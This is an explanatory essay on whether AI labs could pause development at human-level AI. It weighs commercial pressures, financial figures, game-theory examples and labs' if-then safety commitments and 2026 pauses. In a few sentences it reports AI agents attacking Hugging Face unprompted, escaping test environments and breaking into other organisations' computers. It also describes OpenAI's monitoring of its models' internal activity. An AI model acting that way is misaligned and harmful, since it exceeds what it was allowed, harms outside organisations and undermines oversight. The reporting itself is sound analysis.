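# Whether AI could be paused at human level, when stopping would cost most

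## Why might human-level AI be the hardest moment to pause?

The idea of slowing or stopping AI development reached a wide public in 2023, when an open letter asked every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, and the laboratories went on training. People who want a slowdown still disagree about its timing. Some want a halt as soon as possible. Others would wait until AI systems roughly match skilled people, because systems that good could help make their successors safe. Critics of waiting reply that companies and governments would then have more reason to continue than they have today, so nobody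 would stop.

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work of skilled people, including AI research. Other writers define it differently. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, counts an AI as human-level if it does most jobs at least as well as skilled humans. His definition includes manual work, but it requires most jobs rather than nearly all intellectual work. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is more capable, and Quartz describes it as millions of systems smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed. AI could meet one of these definitions years before another.

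A pause is a halt to building more capable AI, though companies can keep using and selling the systems they already have. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. Support for pacing is not evidence of support for a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) asked for pacing and added that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In the same essay he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and in November 2026 he delayed the initial training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported.

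### The surgical pause

In 2023, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described the plan of waiting and then stopping as a "surgical pause". He was summarizing a debate about whether to pause AI among people who all thought it was dangerous. Under this plan, the pause begins just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts almost as long as the front-runner's lead over its nearest rival. If Western laboratories were about to build dangerous AI and China was two years behind, Alexander reckoned that the pause should last 1.9999 years, which would allow the most safety research possible while the West still got there first. People in the field call this "burning the lead", because the leader spends the time on safety work instead of on staying ahead. In theory, a single leading laboratory could do this alone, without a treaty or law.

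Two beliefs support starting a pause late. One is that AI below human level cannot cause a catastrophe, so an earlier pause would spend time on a danger that has not arrived. The other is that advanced AI makes safety research more productive, because researchers can study it and because it can do some of the research itself. Amodei, who wants to pace AI development rather than pause it, reasons similarly about timing. He thinks slowing down in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and he compares studying them for safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two spent on current models, however, could greatly reduce the risk.

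Alexander himself recognized a weakness in the plan, which is that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how long the lead is. According to WPXI, Amodei, an industry insider, estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a company pausing alone would use up its lead in a few months, while all the American companies pausing together might have a year.

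### The objection

Dickens published his post on 13 July 2026 on his website and the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources. He wants a pause as soon as possible and concedes that this would also be hard, but he gives four reasons why a pause at human level would be harder.

The most obvious reason is money. Human-level AI would be so valuable that developers would be intensely tempted to build the next version, and industry lobbyists would fight any halt. Quartz reports that Amodei himself has called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap". A commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, cites a precedent from aviation, where pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max.

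Dickens's argument needs some qualification, though. A pause leaves existing systems in use, so a company that stopped at human level could still rent out human-level labour. It would lose the extra money a better model would have earned, plus the customers who leave for a rival that did not stop. The loss of customers could be very expensive, because if several companies sell equally good systems and compete on price, most of the profit may come from being slightly ahead. But that loss comes from stopping alone, and it mostly disappears if the rivals stop too.

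Dickens's next reason is that an AI able to speed up safety research could also speed up capabilities research. He expects it to be better at the latter, because capability gains are easy to measure and AI tends to do best at tasks with measurable results. He notes that recent models have improved more at mathematics and coding than at writing or philosophy. A finding from late 2026 is consistent with this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought AI's own help explained much of the increase, according to WPXI. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so we can infer little from it about how much AI helps with safety research, much of which is hard to score.

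A pause that worked would reduce this worry, because it would forbid capability research and allow safety research. Dickens doubts that it would work, because if progress that once took a team of PhDs now takes one person in a garage with the latest model, inspectors will struggle to find that person. The definition of a pause makes this problem worse, because it lets the latest model stay on sale. But one person in a garage would struggle to train a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached so far) as long as training takes large numbers of specialised chips. Dickens's objection becomes stronger as better methods make it possible to train on smaller machines.

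Dickens is also concerned about developers' judgement, though he says this applies more to a company stopping alone than to a coordinated pause. Some people hope that responsible developers will stay ahead until the last minute and then use their lead to work on safety. Dickens points out that a developer that stops at that point is sure to lose its profits, and another company may cause the disaster anyway, whereas the loss from continuing is only possible. He doesn't expect executives in that position to assess the risk rationally, because everything around them would push them to believe they should continue.

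This is a prediction about how a few people will think under pressure, and the evidence so far is mostly their own testimony. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or substantial parts of its lead, for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the company sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. Even a perfect record would not resolve Dickens's worry, because far more money would be at stake at human level than Anthropic has yet turned down.

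Dickens's last reason is that human-level AI might change society so much that plans made beforehand no longer fit. Labour that is cheaper and faster than human labour, and that anyone can copy at will, would remake the economy in ways he does not claim to foresee. It seems risky to him to wait until then to carry out a plan made beforehand. He is surely right that the plan would be less reliable, but it is less clear that the upheaval would make a pause harder, since a society in turmoil might also do things that today's would not consider. For example, the public already dislikes AI, and Dickens himself hopes that if AI starts taking people's jobs, their anger will outweigh the economic incentive to continue.

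### When would an actor stop?

Dickens gives no formula, but a simple one helps to sort his reasons. An actor, whether a company or a state, stops only if

(risk removed by stopping) × (its own loss in a catastrophe) > (profit forgone) + (chance a rival takes over) × (value of the lead)

or, in letters, r × L > P + q × V. For a state, P and V include military and political advantage as well as money. L is the actor's own loss. The owners and staff of a company can lose their money and their lives, but everyone else's lives enter the sum only so far as the company cares about them, which is why a company might carry on where the public would want it to stop.

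The risk removed, r, is itself tied to the rival. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe if the actor goes straight on, and s the smaller chance if it stops, does its safety work and then resumes. Suppose that a rival who takes over in the meantime would be exactly as dangerous as the actor would have been. Then stopping changes the risk from p to (1 − q) × s + q × p, and the risk removed is

r = (1 − q) × (p − s).

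A higher q weakens the case for a pause in two ways. It lowers the left side of the inequality, because safety work does no good if somebody else builds the dangerous system, and it raises the right side, because whoever pauses may lose the lead.

In an invented example, p is 10 per cent, s is 4 per cent, and L, P and V are 1,000, 20 and 40 in the same unit. If no rival can take over, stopping removes 6 percentage points of risk. The left side is 60 and the right side is 20, so the actor stops. If a rival has an even chance of taking over, stopping removes only 3 points. The left side falls to 30 and the right side rises to 40, so the actor continues, even though the technology is just as dangerous and profitable as before. Burning the lead also has to end before the lead runs out, because q stays small while the rival is well behind and climbs steeply afterwards.

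Dickens's reasons mostly affect the right side. Economic temptation raises P and V, and research that is easier to hide raises q. Distorted judgement does not change the true values but lowers executives' estimate of r. The two beliefs behind the surgical pause concern the left side. If today's AI cannot cause a catastrophe, p is close to zero and stopping now removes almost no risk. If advanced AI makes safety research more productive, a late pause will lower s more than an early one could. Alexander's plan and Dickens's objection can therefore both be right, in which case a late pause would be more useful than an early one but less likely to happen.

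An actor's estimate of r also depends on how much it thinks careful engineering can achieve without a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI is not fixed, but depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern the technology. If he is right, a careful company can lower p while it keeps working, so stopping removes less risk. thezvi replies that Amodei has to take this position, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier. The belief may still be true, but it is the kind that Dickens expects commercial pressure to encourage.

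Both sides of the inequality grow as AI becomes more capable. On the left, p was very low for the chatbots of 2023. By the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. L also grows, from a lawsuit or a lost customer to the death of everyone in the building. On the right, better systems earn more, and once AI speeds up AI research, each month of pausing lets a rival gain more ground than it would now. But if the speed-up favours whoever is already in front, the lead may widen, and q would then fall.

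The objection therefore holds only if the right side grows more than the left in absolute terms, not in percentages. Suppose the left side is 2 today and the right side is 10. An outside push of a little more than 8, from a law, a fine or public anger, would make the actor stop. Suppose that at human level the figures are 30 and 40, as in the example with the threatening rival. The left side has grown fifteenfold and the right side only fourfold, but a pause is now harder because the push has to exceed 10. If the left side had instead reached 45, the actor would stop without any push. Both outcomes are consistent with the logic of the argument. Dickens has good grounds for thinking that the right side will grow a great deal, but he does not compare that growth with the growth of the danger, and his own counterpoint about public anger implies that the outside push may grow too.

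The pull to continue might keep rising past human level for as long as there is anything left to gain, since systems well beyond that level would presumably be worth more. The case against waiting requires only that the gap between pull and fear be wider at human level than it is now. Now is also closer to human level than this comparison suggests. Dickens admits in a footnote that by the time a pause has political support and a workable policy behind it, "as soon as possible" may already mean "at human level".

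## What would a leading company lose by stopping?

In October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. American law requires companies selling shares to the public to tell investors what could hurt their business, and Anthropic listed its own caution among the risks. It warned that precautions its rivals did not share "could slow our capability gains", a line that Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* highlighted. The filing also contains figures that allow a rough estimate of P, the profit a company gives up by stopping, and V, the value of its lead.

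### The money at stake

A company's run rate is its current revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. OpenAI is still private, and its figures are much less certain. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), a source told Reuters in October that OpenAI had told investors its run rate was $50 billion and projected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI declined to comment.

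US securities rules require an outside auditor to check the full-year accounts in a prospectus, but not the part-year accounts. *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (Financial Express, 2026) gives the annual and half-year figures below, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the third-quarter figures.

| Figure | Amount | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
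| Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 2024 and 2025 | $41 million, $386 million, $4.59 billion | Outside auditor, under US rules |
| Anthropic's operating loss in 2024 and 2025 | $2.98 billion, $8.06 billion | Outside auditor, under US rules |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Revenue $16.29 billion, operating loss $693 million | The company; no audit required |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Revenue $17.0 billion, operating loss $567 million | The company; no audit required |
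| Anthropic's run rate, end of October 2026 | About $81 billion | The company's own measure |
| OpenAI's run rate, October 2026 | $50 billion | One unnamed source |

Large financial commitments, like revenue on this scale, give a company a reason to keep going. By 10 November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Much of that spending stretches to 2045, but $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. If revenue stayed at $81 billion, those payments would take 87 cents of every dollar before Anthropic had paid its staff. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years and expects to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month from December, according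 to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Six weeks of SpaceXAI fees would come to about $4.3 billion, whether or not the chips were training a new model.

Anthropic could still afford a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, and the listing brought in about $79 billion more. Together, these sums would cover nearly three years of payments at the 2026–27 rate, even with no revenue. So, at least for a pause of a year or so, the commercial case against stopping is about what the company would give up rather than whether it would survive.

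A leading company's revenue depends heavily on new models. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old. Some of that revenue would have come in without the new models, because many customers move to the newest Claude when it comes out and would otherwise have kept paying for the old one. But a company that stopped releasing models while its rivals continued couldn't count on those customers to stay. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led the market for long.

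New models also help to build their successors. Recursive self-improvement is the field's term for AI systems improving the next generation of AI with less and less human involvement, and Anthropic presents an early form of it to investors as a commercial strength. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Anthropic told investors that these gains compound, "continuously accelerating our pace of development". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve full recursive self-improvement.

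A company selling shares has reason to exaggerate its momentum, but METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed supports part of the claim. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. At that rate, a rival makes as much progress in six weeks as it once would have made in more than eleven.

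Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing, and that the price closed that day at $97.17. That valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares. The new shareholders can't forbid a pause. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. The company's legal form also requires it to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' profits.

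The founders therefore have unusual freedom to stop. They also own about a tenth of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The voting structure lets the founders keep that promise, but their stake still gives them a financial reason not to stop.

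The rest of the economy has a stake too. Roughly 40 per cent of the stock market depends on optimism about AI, and a record third of American wealth is in those shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In the autumn of 2026, Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever, and SpaceX had agreed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). A general halt would frighten pension funds and chipmakers as well as the owners of AI companies, and all of them could lobby against it.

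### What a delay costs

A simple model shows how the cost of a pause grows with the company. Suppose that revenue follows a steady growth curve and that a pause freezes it for a time d, after which it climbs along the same curve, only later. Over a horizon T, the company loses the last stretch of the curve, when revenue would have been highest, and gets instead an equally long stretch at the starting rate. If R is the starting run rate and revenue multiplies by g every year, then

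loss = R × (g^T − g^(T−d)) / ln g − R × d.

If a company with a run rate of $65 billion, tripling every year, froze its growth for six weeks, it would lose about $13.6 billion in revenue over the following twelve months. It would miss out on the $21.1 billion it would have taken in during the last six weeks of that period, and would get six extra weeks at the starting rate, worth $7.5 billion. A company with a run rate of $6.5 billion would lose a tenth as much, about $1.4 billion. Anthropic, at $81 billion, would lose $17 billion. In the third quarter of 2025 its revenue was $1.4 billion, a run rate of $5.6 billion, so the same pause would have cost it about a fourteenth as much a year earlier. This illustrates the critics' argument that the same pause costs a company more as it grows.

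The estimated loss depends on the assumption that revenue triples in a year. If revenue grew by only half, stopping for six weeks would cost the $65 billion company $3.5 billion. If revenue kept growing by 45 per cent a quarter, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter, it would more than quadruple in a year and the cost would be about $23 billion. If revenue tripled again in a second year, the loss over the two years would reach $56 billion, but that would require a run rate of $585 billion, which nobody should count on.

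As long as customers don't leave for rivals, these figures are upper bounds. Existing models would keep selling during a pause, and customers would probably keep finding new uses for them, so revenue would still grow. A delay in training also wouldn't affect sales until the new model would have come out, so the company would lose revenue for only part of the twelve months. Lost profit would also be smaller than lost revenue, because some costs fall with sales, though fixed bills for chips would limit the savings.

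Investors did not treat a short delay as a disaster. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day it announced its six-week delay, WPXI reported. That added nearly $200 billion to the value of the shares then outstanding, while the company stood to lose perhaps $17 billion in sales. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives good reasons to doubt that the delay caused the gain. The index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy it, and the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The episode is decent evidence that investors can tolerate a six-week delay, but very little evidence of how they would react to an open-ended halt, which would threaten the growth that justifies the share price.

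### The staff

The people who would have to carry out a pause own shares in the company. Anthropic's listing made thousands of its employees millionaires, according to Gulf News. If the company stopped work on capabilities, their shares would probably fall, because the value of shares depends on future profits, and the researchers who train new models would lose their usual work. Some would leave for a rival that was still hiring. The company would then lack people it needed when it resumed, and the rival would catch up sooner. Managers who foresee this have a reason not to pause at all.

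Staff can overrule a board. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but reinstated him within days after most of the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The dispute wasn't about a pause, but it showed how little authority a board has when its employees can leave together for another company.

People who have thought about this problem suggest several remedies. A company could warn its staff early that a pause may come and give each researcher a second role, usually in safety, to take up if it does. It could offer long paid leave to those with nothing to do, which would keep them from joining rivals. It could also pay people in cash rather than shares, or buy back the shares they already have, so that a halt would no longer cost them their savings.

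Paid leave looks affordable. If a company paid a thousand researchers $2 million each to stay at home for a year, it would spend $2 billion, about a seventh of what six weeks cost in the example above. Buying back employees' shares looks much harder to afford. At the close of the first day's trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion counting only the shares outstanding and about $1.75 trillion counting options and restricted shares too. The $450 billion difference is more than twice the company's cash, though not all of it necessarily belongs to staff. A buyback would have been cheap when the company was small, so this remedy too gets more expensive with delay. The listing may partly reduce employees' financial stake at no cost to the company, since those who are allowed to sell can put their money elsewhere, but they may not want to sell shares that have just risen.

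Anthropic has already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to second roles in safety, security and monitoring during its delay, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). However, smaller-scale research continues, and six weeks is too short to make many people look for another job.

Not all employees want to press on. In 2026, more than 1,300 of them, from every leading American AI company, signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. They didn't ask for a pause, and they accept that "intense competitive pressure" stops any one company from slowing down alone. Someone who signed the letter might well still leave a company that stopped by itself.

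### A race between two companies

Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by continuing, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. That label may be wrong, and companies in a slightly different game could stop much more easily.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, companies A and B must each decide whether to stop or continue. Leaving danger aside, each earns 10 if both continue and 8 if both stop, since their existing systems still sell. If only one continues, it takes customers from the other and earns 14, while the one that stopped earns 3. A catastrophe would cost each of them 100, whoever caused it. There is no risk if both stop. Someone who thinks the danger is small puts the chance of catastrophe at 3 per cent if one company continues and 5 per cent if both do, while someone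 who thinks it is large puts the chances at 10 and 15 per cent. Subtracting the expected loss from the earnings gives the last two columns, with A's result first.

| Choices | Earnings alone | If the danger is small | If the danger is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| A stops, B continues | 3, 14 | 0, 11 | −7, 4 |
| A continues, B stops | 14, 3 | 11, 0 | 4, −7 |
| Both continue | 10, 10 | 5, 5 | −5, −5 |

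When the danger is small, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If B stops, A gets 11 by continuing and 8 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 5 by continuing and 0 by stopping. So A continues, B reasons the same way, and they get 5 each when they could have had 8. Promises don't help, because each would gain by breaking its own. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a fine of more than 5 for continuing.

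When the danger is large, A does best by doing whatever B does. If B stops, A gets 8 by stopping rather than 4 by continuing, and if B continues, A gets −5 by continuing rather than −7 by stopping. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither company needs a fine to keep it from cheating if it is confident enough that the other will stop. With these numbers, A should stop if it thinks the chance that B will stop is more than one in three.

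Which game the companies are playing depends on how dangerous they think it would be for one to continue after its rival had stopped. Continuing alone earns 6 more than stopping together, so if a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a company would stop alongside its rival only if it put the risk of continuing alone above 6 per cent. Believing that racing is dangerous isn't enough, because if the risk were 9 per cent with both companies racing but 3 per cent with only one continuing, both would continue and end up with 1 each.

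Two companies may both continue if each trusts its own care more than the other's, even though each thinks the risk is highest when both continue. Suppose each believes that it would run a 3 per cent risk if it continued alone, that the other would run 10 per cent, and that both together would run 15. Each would continue if the other stopped, because it trusts itself, and would also continue if the other did, because falling behind would be even worse. By their own estimates they would finish at −5 each, and neither would think it had been reckless. Much the same can happen if A thinks the danger is large and B thinks it is small, because B will continue whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will continue too.

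Leading companies talk as though they were in the assurance game. Altman says that pacing is in everyone's interest, and Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would pace AI development only if the rest of the industry did. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, because it also wants its rival to stop. Actions that involve a sacrifice are better evidence, and Anthropic's decision to delay a training run without waiting for anyone else is a small example.

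Approaching human level could push the companies back towards the prisoner's dilemma. If all the earnings in the table grew tenfold and the loss from a catastrophe stayed at 100, continuing alone would earn 60 more than stopping together, and either company would prefer a joint stop only if the risk exceeded 60 per cent. This is the strongest commercial argument for pausing early. Its weak point is the assumption that the loss stays at 100, since a company worth ten times as much also has more to lose. If the loss also grew tenfold, the threshold would stay at 6 per cent.

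The real industry has more than two companies, and a joint stop would affect them differently. Critics told NPR that a slowdown among the largest developers could entrench them just as others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). If the critics are right, a joint stop is worth more to the leaders than the 8 in the table, and the leaders should find it easier to accept. The companies behind them would find it harder to accept, unless the rules let them catch up to the level where the leaders stopped.

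### What existing systems would still earn

Supporters of a pause reply that the commercial case leaves out how much a company would keep. It could still sell its existing systems, and the people and chips meant for the next model could help customers use the current one. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, make a similar argument for a narrower measure, a temporary limit on automated AI research. They say the limit need not slow innovation overall, because talent and computing power could go into spreading AI through the economy.

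We can test the reply on the $65 billion company. If it didn't pause and its revenue kept tripling, it would take in about $118 billion over the next year. The table shows what would happen if it stopped for that whole year.

| Sales during the pause | Revenue over the year | Loss compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|
| Grow by 73 per cent, as more customers adopt existing systems | $87 billion | $32 billion |
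| Stay level | $65 billion | $53 billion |
| Fall by half, as customers leave for rivals | $47 billion | $71 billion |

In the first, favourable case, the company keeps almost three-quarters of the revenue it would have had and falls $32 billion short. In the last case it keeps only two-fifths. Wider use of existing systems can therefore remove a large part of the loss, but hardly ever all of it.

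A leading company could keep growing without any new model. By the end of September 2026 Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950 a year before, according to Financial Express. They included over half of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, but only about 30 per cent of the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Most Global 2000 companies could therefore still become large customers, and existing customers may have plenty of work they have not yet handed over.

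The unfavourable case is realistic for a company that stops alone. Anthropic's five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, so losing a few of them would do serious damage. Rivals could attract them without being at the frontier. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. The Chinese company Moonshot charges half as much for its latest model as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. After a year without improvement, Anthropic would be charging a premium for models no better than free ones. It makes little difference to the company that stopped which rival gets the money, though the newsletter ChinaTalk expects that revenue lost by American companies in a slowdown would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

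Even if every rival stopped too, the companies would keep more of their revenue than of their profit. They would still compete on price, and prices are already falling fast. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent in September. An analyst at Morningstar, an investment research firm, thinks total spending would hold up even if prices fell by 90 per cent, if usage keeps growing at its current pace. But the companies would then have to do far more work for the same money, while paying for chips they ordered because they expected growth.

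The reply is stronger at human level in one respect, because businesses would need years to reorganise around the system left on sale, and the company could keep growing for a long time without improving it. Stopping might mean giving up even larger profits from the next model, but with so many customers still to reach, the company would not lose the income it needs to pay its bills.

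## Have AI companies stopped when their own safety rules told them to?

AI companies foresaw that they would be tempted to keep going, and tried to bind themselves before the temptation grew. They have mainly used if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated safety step, such as stopping, if a model reaches a stated capability. A company gives up almost nothing at the time it makes such a promise. People who disagree about the danger can also agree on the promise, because those who think dangerous AI is decades away don't expect it to apply soon, and those who think it is close are assured that the company will stop in time.

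The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), an idea borrowed from the biosafety rules of American laboratories. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, an ASL-2 model can give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably and in no more detail than a web search. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge. Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had quadrupled, and at least every three months. If its models were about to outgrow its safeguards, it would stop scaling them up until the safeguards were ready.

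Anthropic also promised to plan for a pause. It would manage its finances so that it could afford to halt training, and customers would keep the models they already had. It has kept its promise in the sense that it could still afford to stop for a year or so.

An early test came in February 2025, when, Infobae reports, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. He delayed the launch, a decision he called painful, even though rivals were hurrying out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and the company released it. The rule did influence a launch under commercial pressure, but the test results also suited the company commercially. If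 the tests had confirmed the danger, Anthropic could still have complied by deliberately weakening the model or postponing its release, without halting any training.

OpenAI's similar rules, the Preparedness Framework, have had two thresholds since the revision described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development. The thresholds apply to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself, which is the category closest to human-level AI. Altman later conceded, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, that the industry's older frameworks dealt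 mainly with releasing finished models and paid less attention to development, the stage at which a company would have to halt training.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped the pledge to stop whenever its safeguards fell short. Its reason, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "that could result in a world that is less safe".

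Anthropic still makes a narrower promise, which amounts to burning its lead. If it has a significant lead, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until the lead runs out. Without such a lead, it no longer promises to stop. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the promise would seldom require a stop longer than that, and often it would require none.

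The company's reason is serious, because stopping removes little risk, and may even add some, if a less careful rival is likely to take over. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it also had rivals and still made the stronger promise. Critics also object that the company both writes the argument that its models are safe and decides whether the argument is strong. People can usually convince themselves of something if enough depends on it. The policy's defenders reply that it preserves the aims of the old one. It does require Anthropic to publish a roadmap of its planned work on security, alignment, safeguards and policy, but a roadmap doesn't specify when the company would have to stop.

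The episode is good evidence for Dickens's prediction. Anthropic made the pledge as a small business and withdrew it after its yearly revenue had grown more than a hundredfold. That growth may not have caused the withdrawal, since the company cited its rivals rather than its sales. But whatever the motive, a pledge does not protect anyone from a company's change of mind if the company can revise it alone.

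Four months later Anthropic asked for a different kind of slowdown. On 4 June it published *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, and warned of a breakthrough that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, was perhaps two years away. Axios described the proposal as a call for a global pause, while The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* described it as a call for the option to pause. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that the proposal could work only if both the United States and China took part, and the blog techtrenches.dev dismissed it as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

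That judgment is too harsh if the companies are in an assurance game, because a conditional promise is the natural first step in one. But the promise has value only when each company can check what the others are doing, and in June none of them could.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

Both leading American companies stopped some of their work in 2026, in several cases after their AI agents had escaped test environments or broken into other organisations' computers.

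The longest stop began in February, the month Anthropic withdrew its pledge. The company held back Mythos, its model with the strongest cyber capabilities, until June, when it released a safer version. In April it had called the model too dangerous for the public. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. If he is right, this stop set its developer back more than any other that year, and no fixed threshold required it. But Anthropic held back a release, not a training run. Customers were using another new model, Claude Opus 4.7, by May, and a developer that delays a launch can still use the finished model in its own research.

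On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model. Under its Preparedness Framework, it then had to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios said this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its cyber capabilities.

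Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider stop. The company had halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, and other research and product work continued. Many jobs involving Astra had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during the security effort, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

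Some of the expense continued after the stop ended. OpenAI now monitors the internal activity of its strongest models as they work, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work needs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects staff to halt the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This is also an if-then commitment, but it applies to a single job instead of a whole company, and it has the advantage that nobody needs to persuade a chief executive first.

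The larger halt was short. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted its biggest run on 28 August. By early September, it had classed Astra as Critical and begun to release it. Customers first got access less than four weeks after the first warning.

According to Nolan (2026), Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents that came to light in late July.

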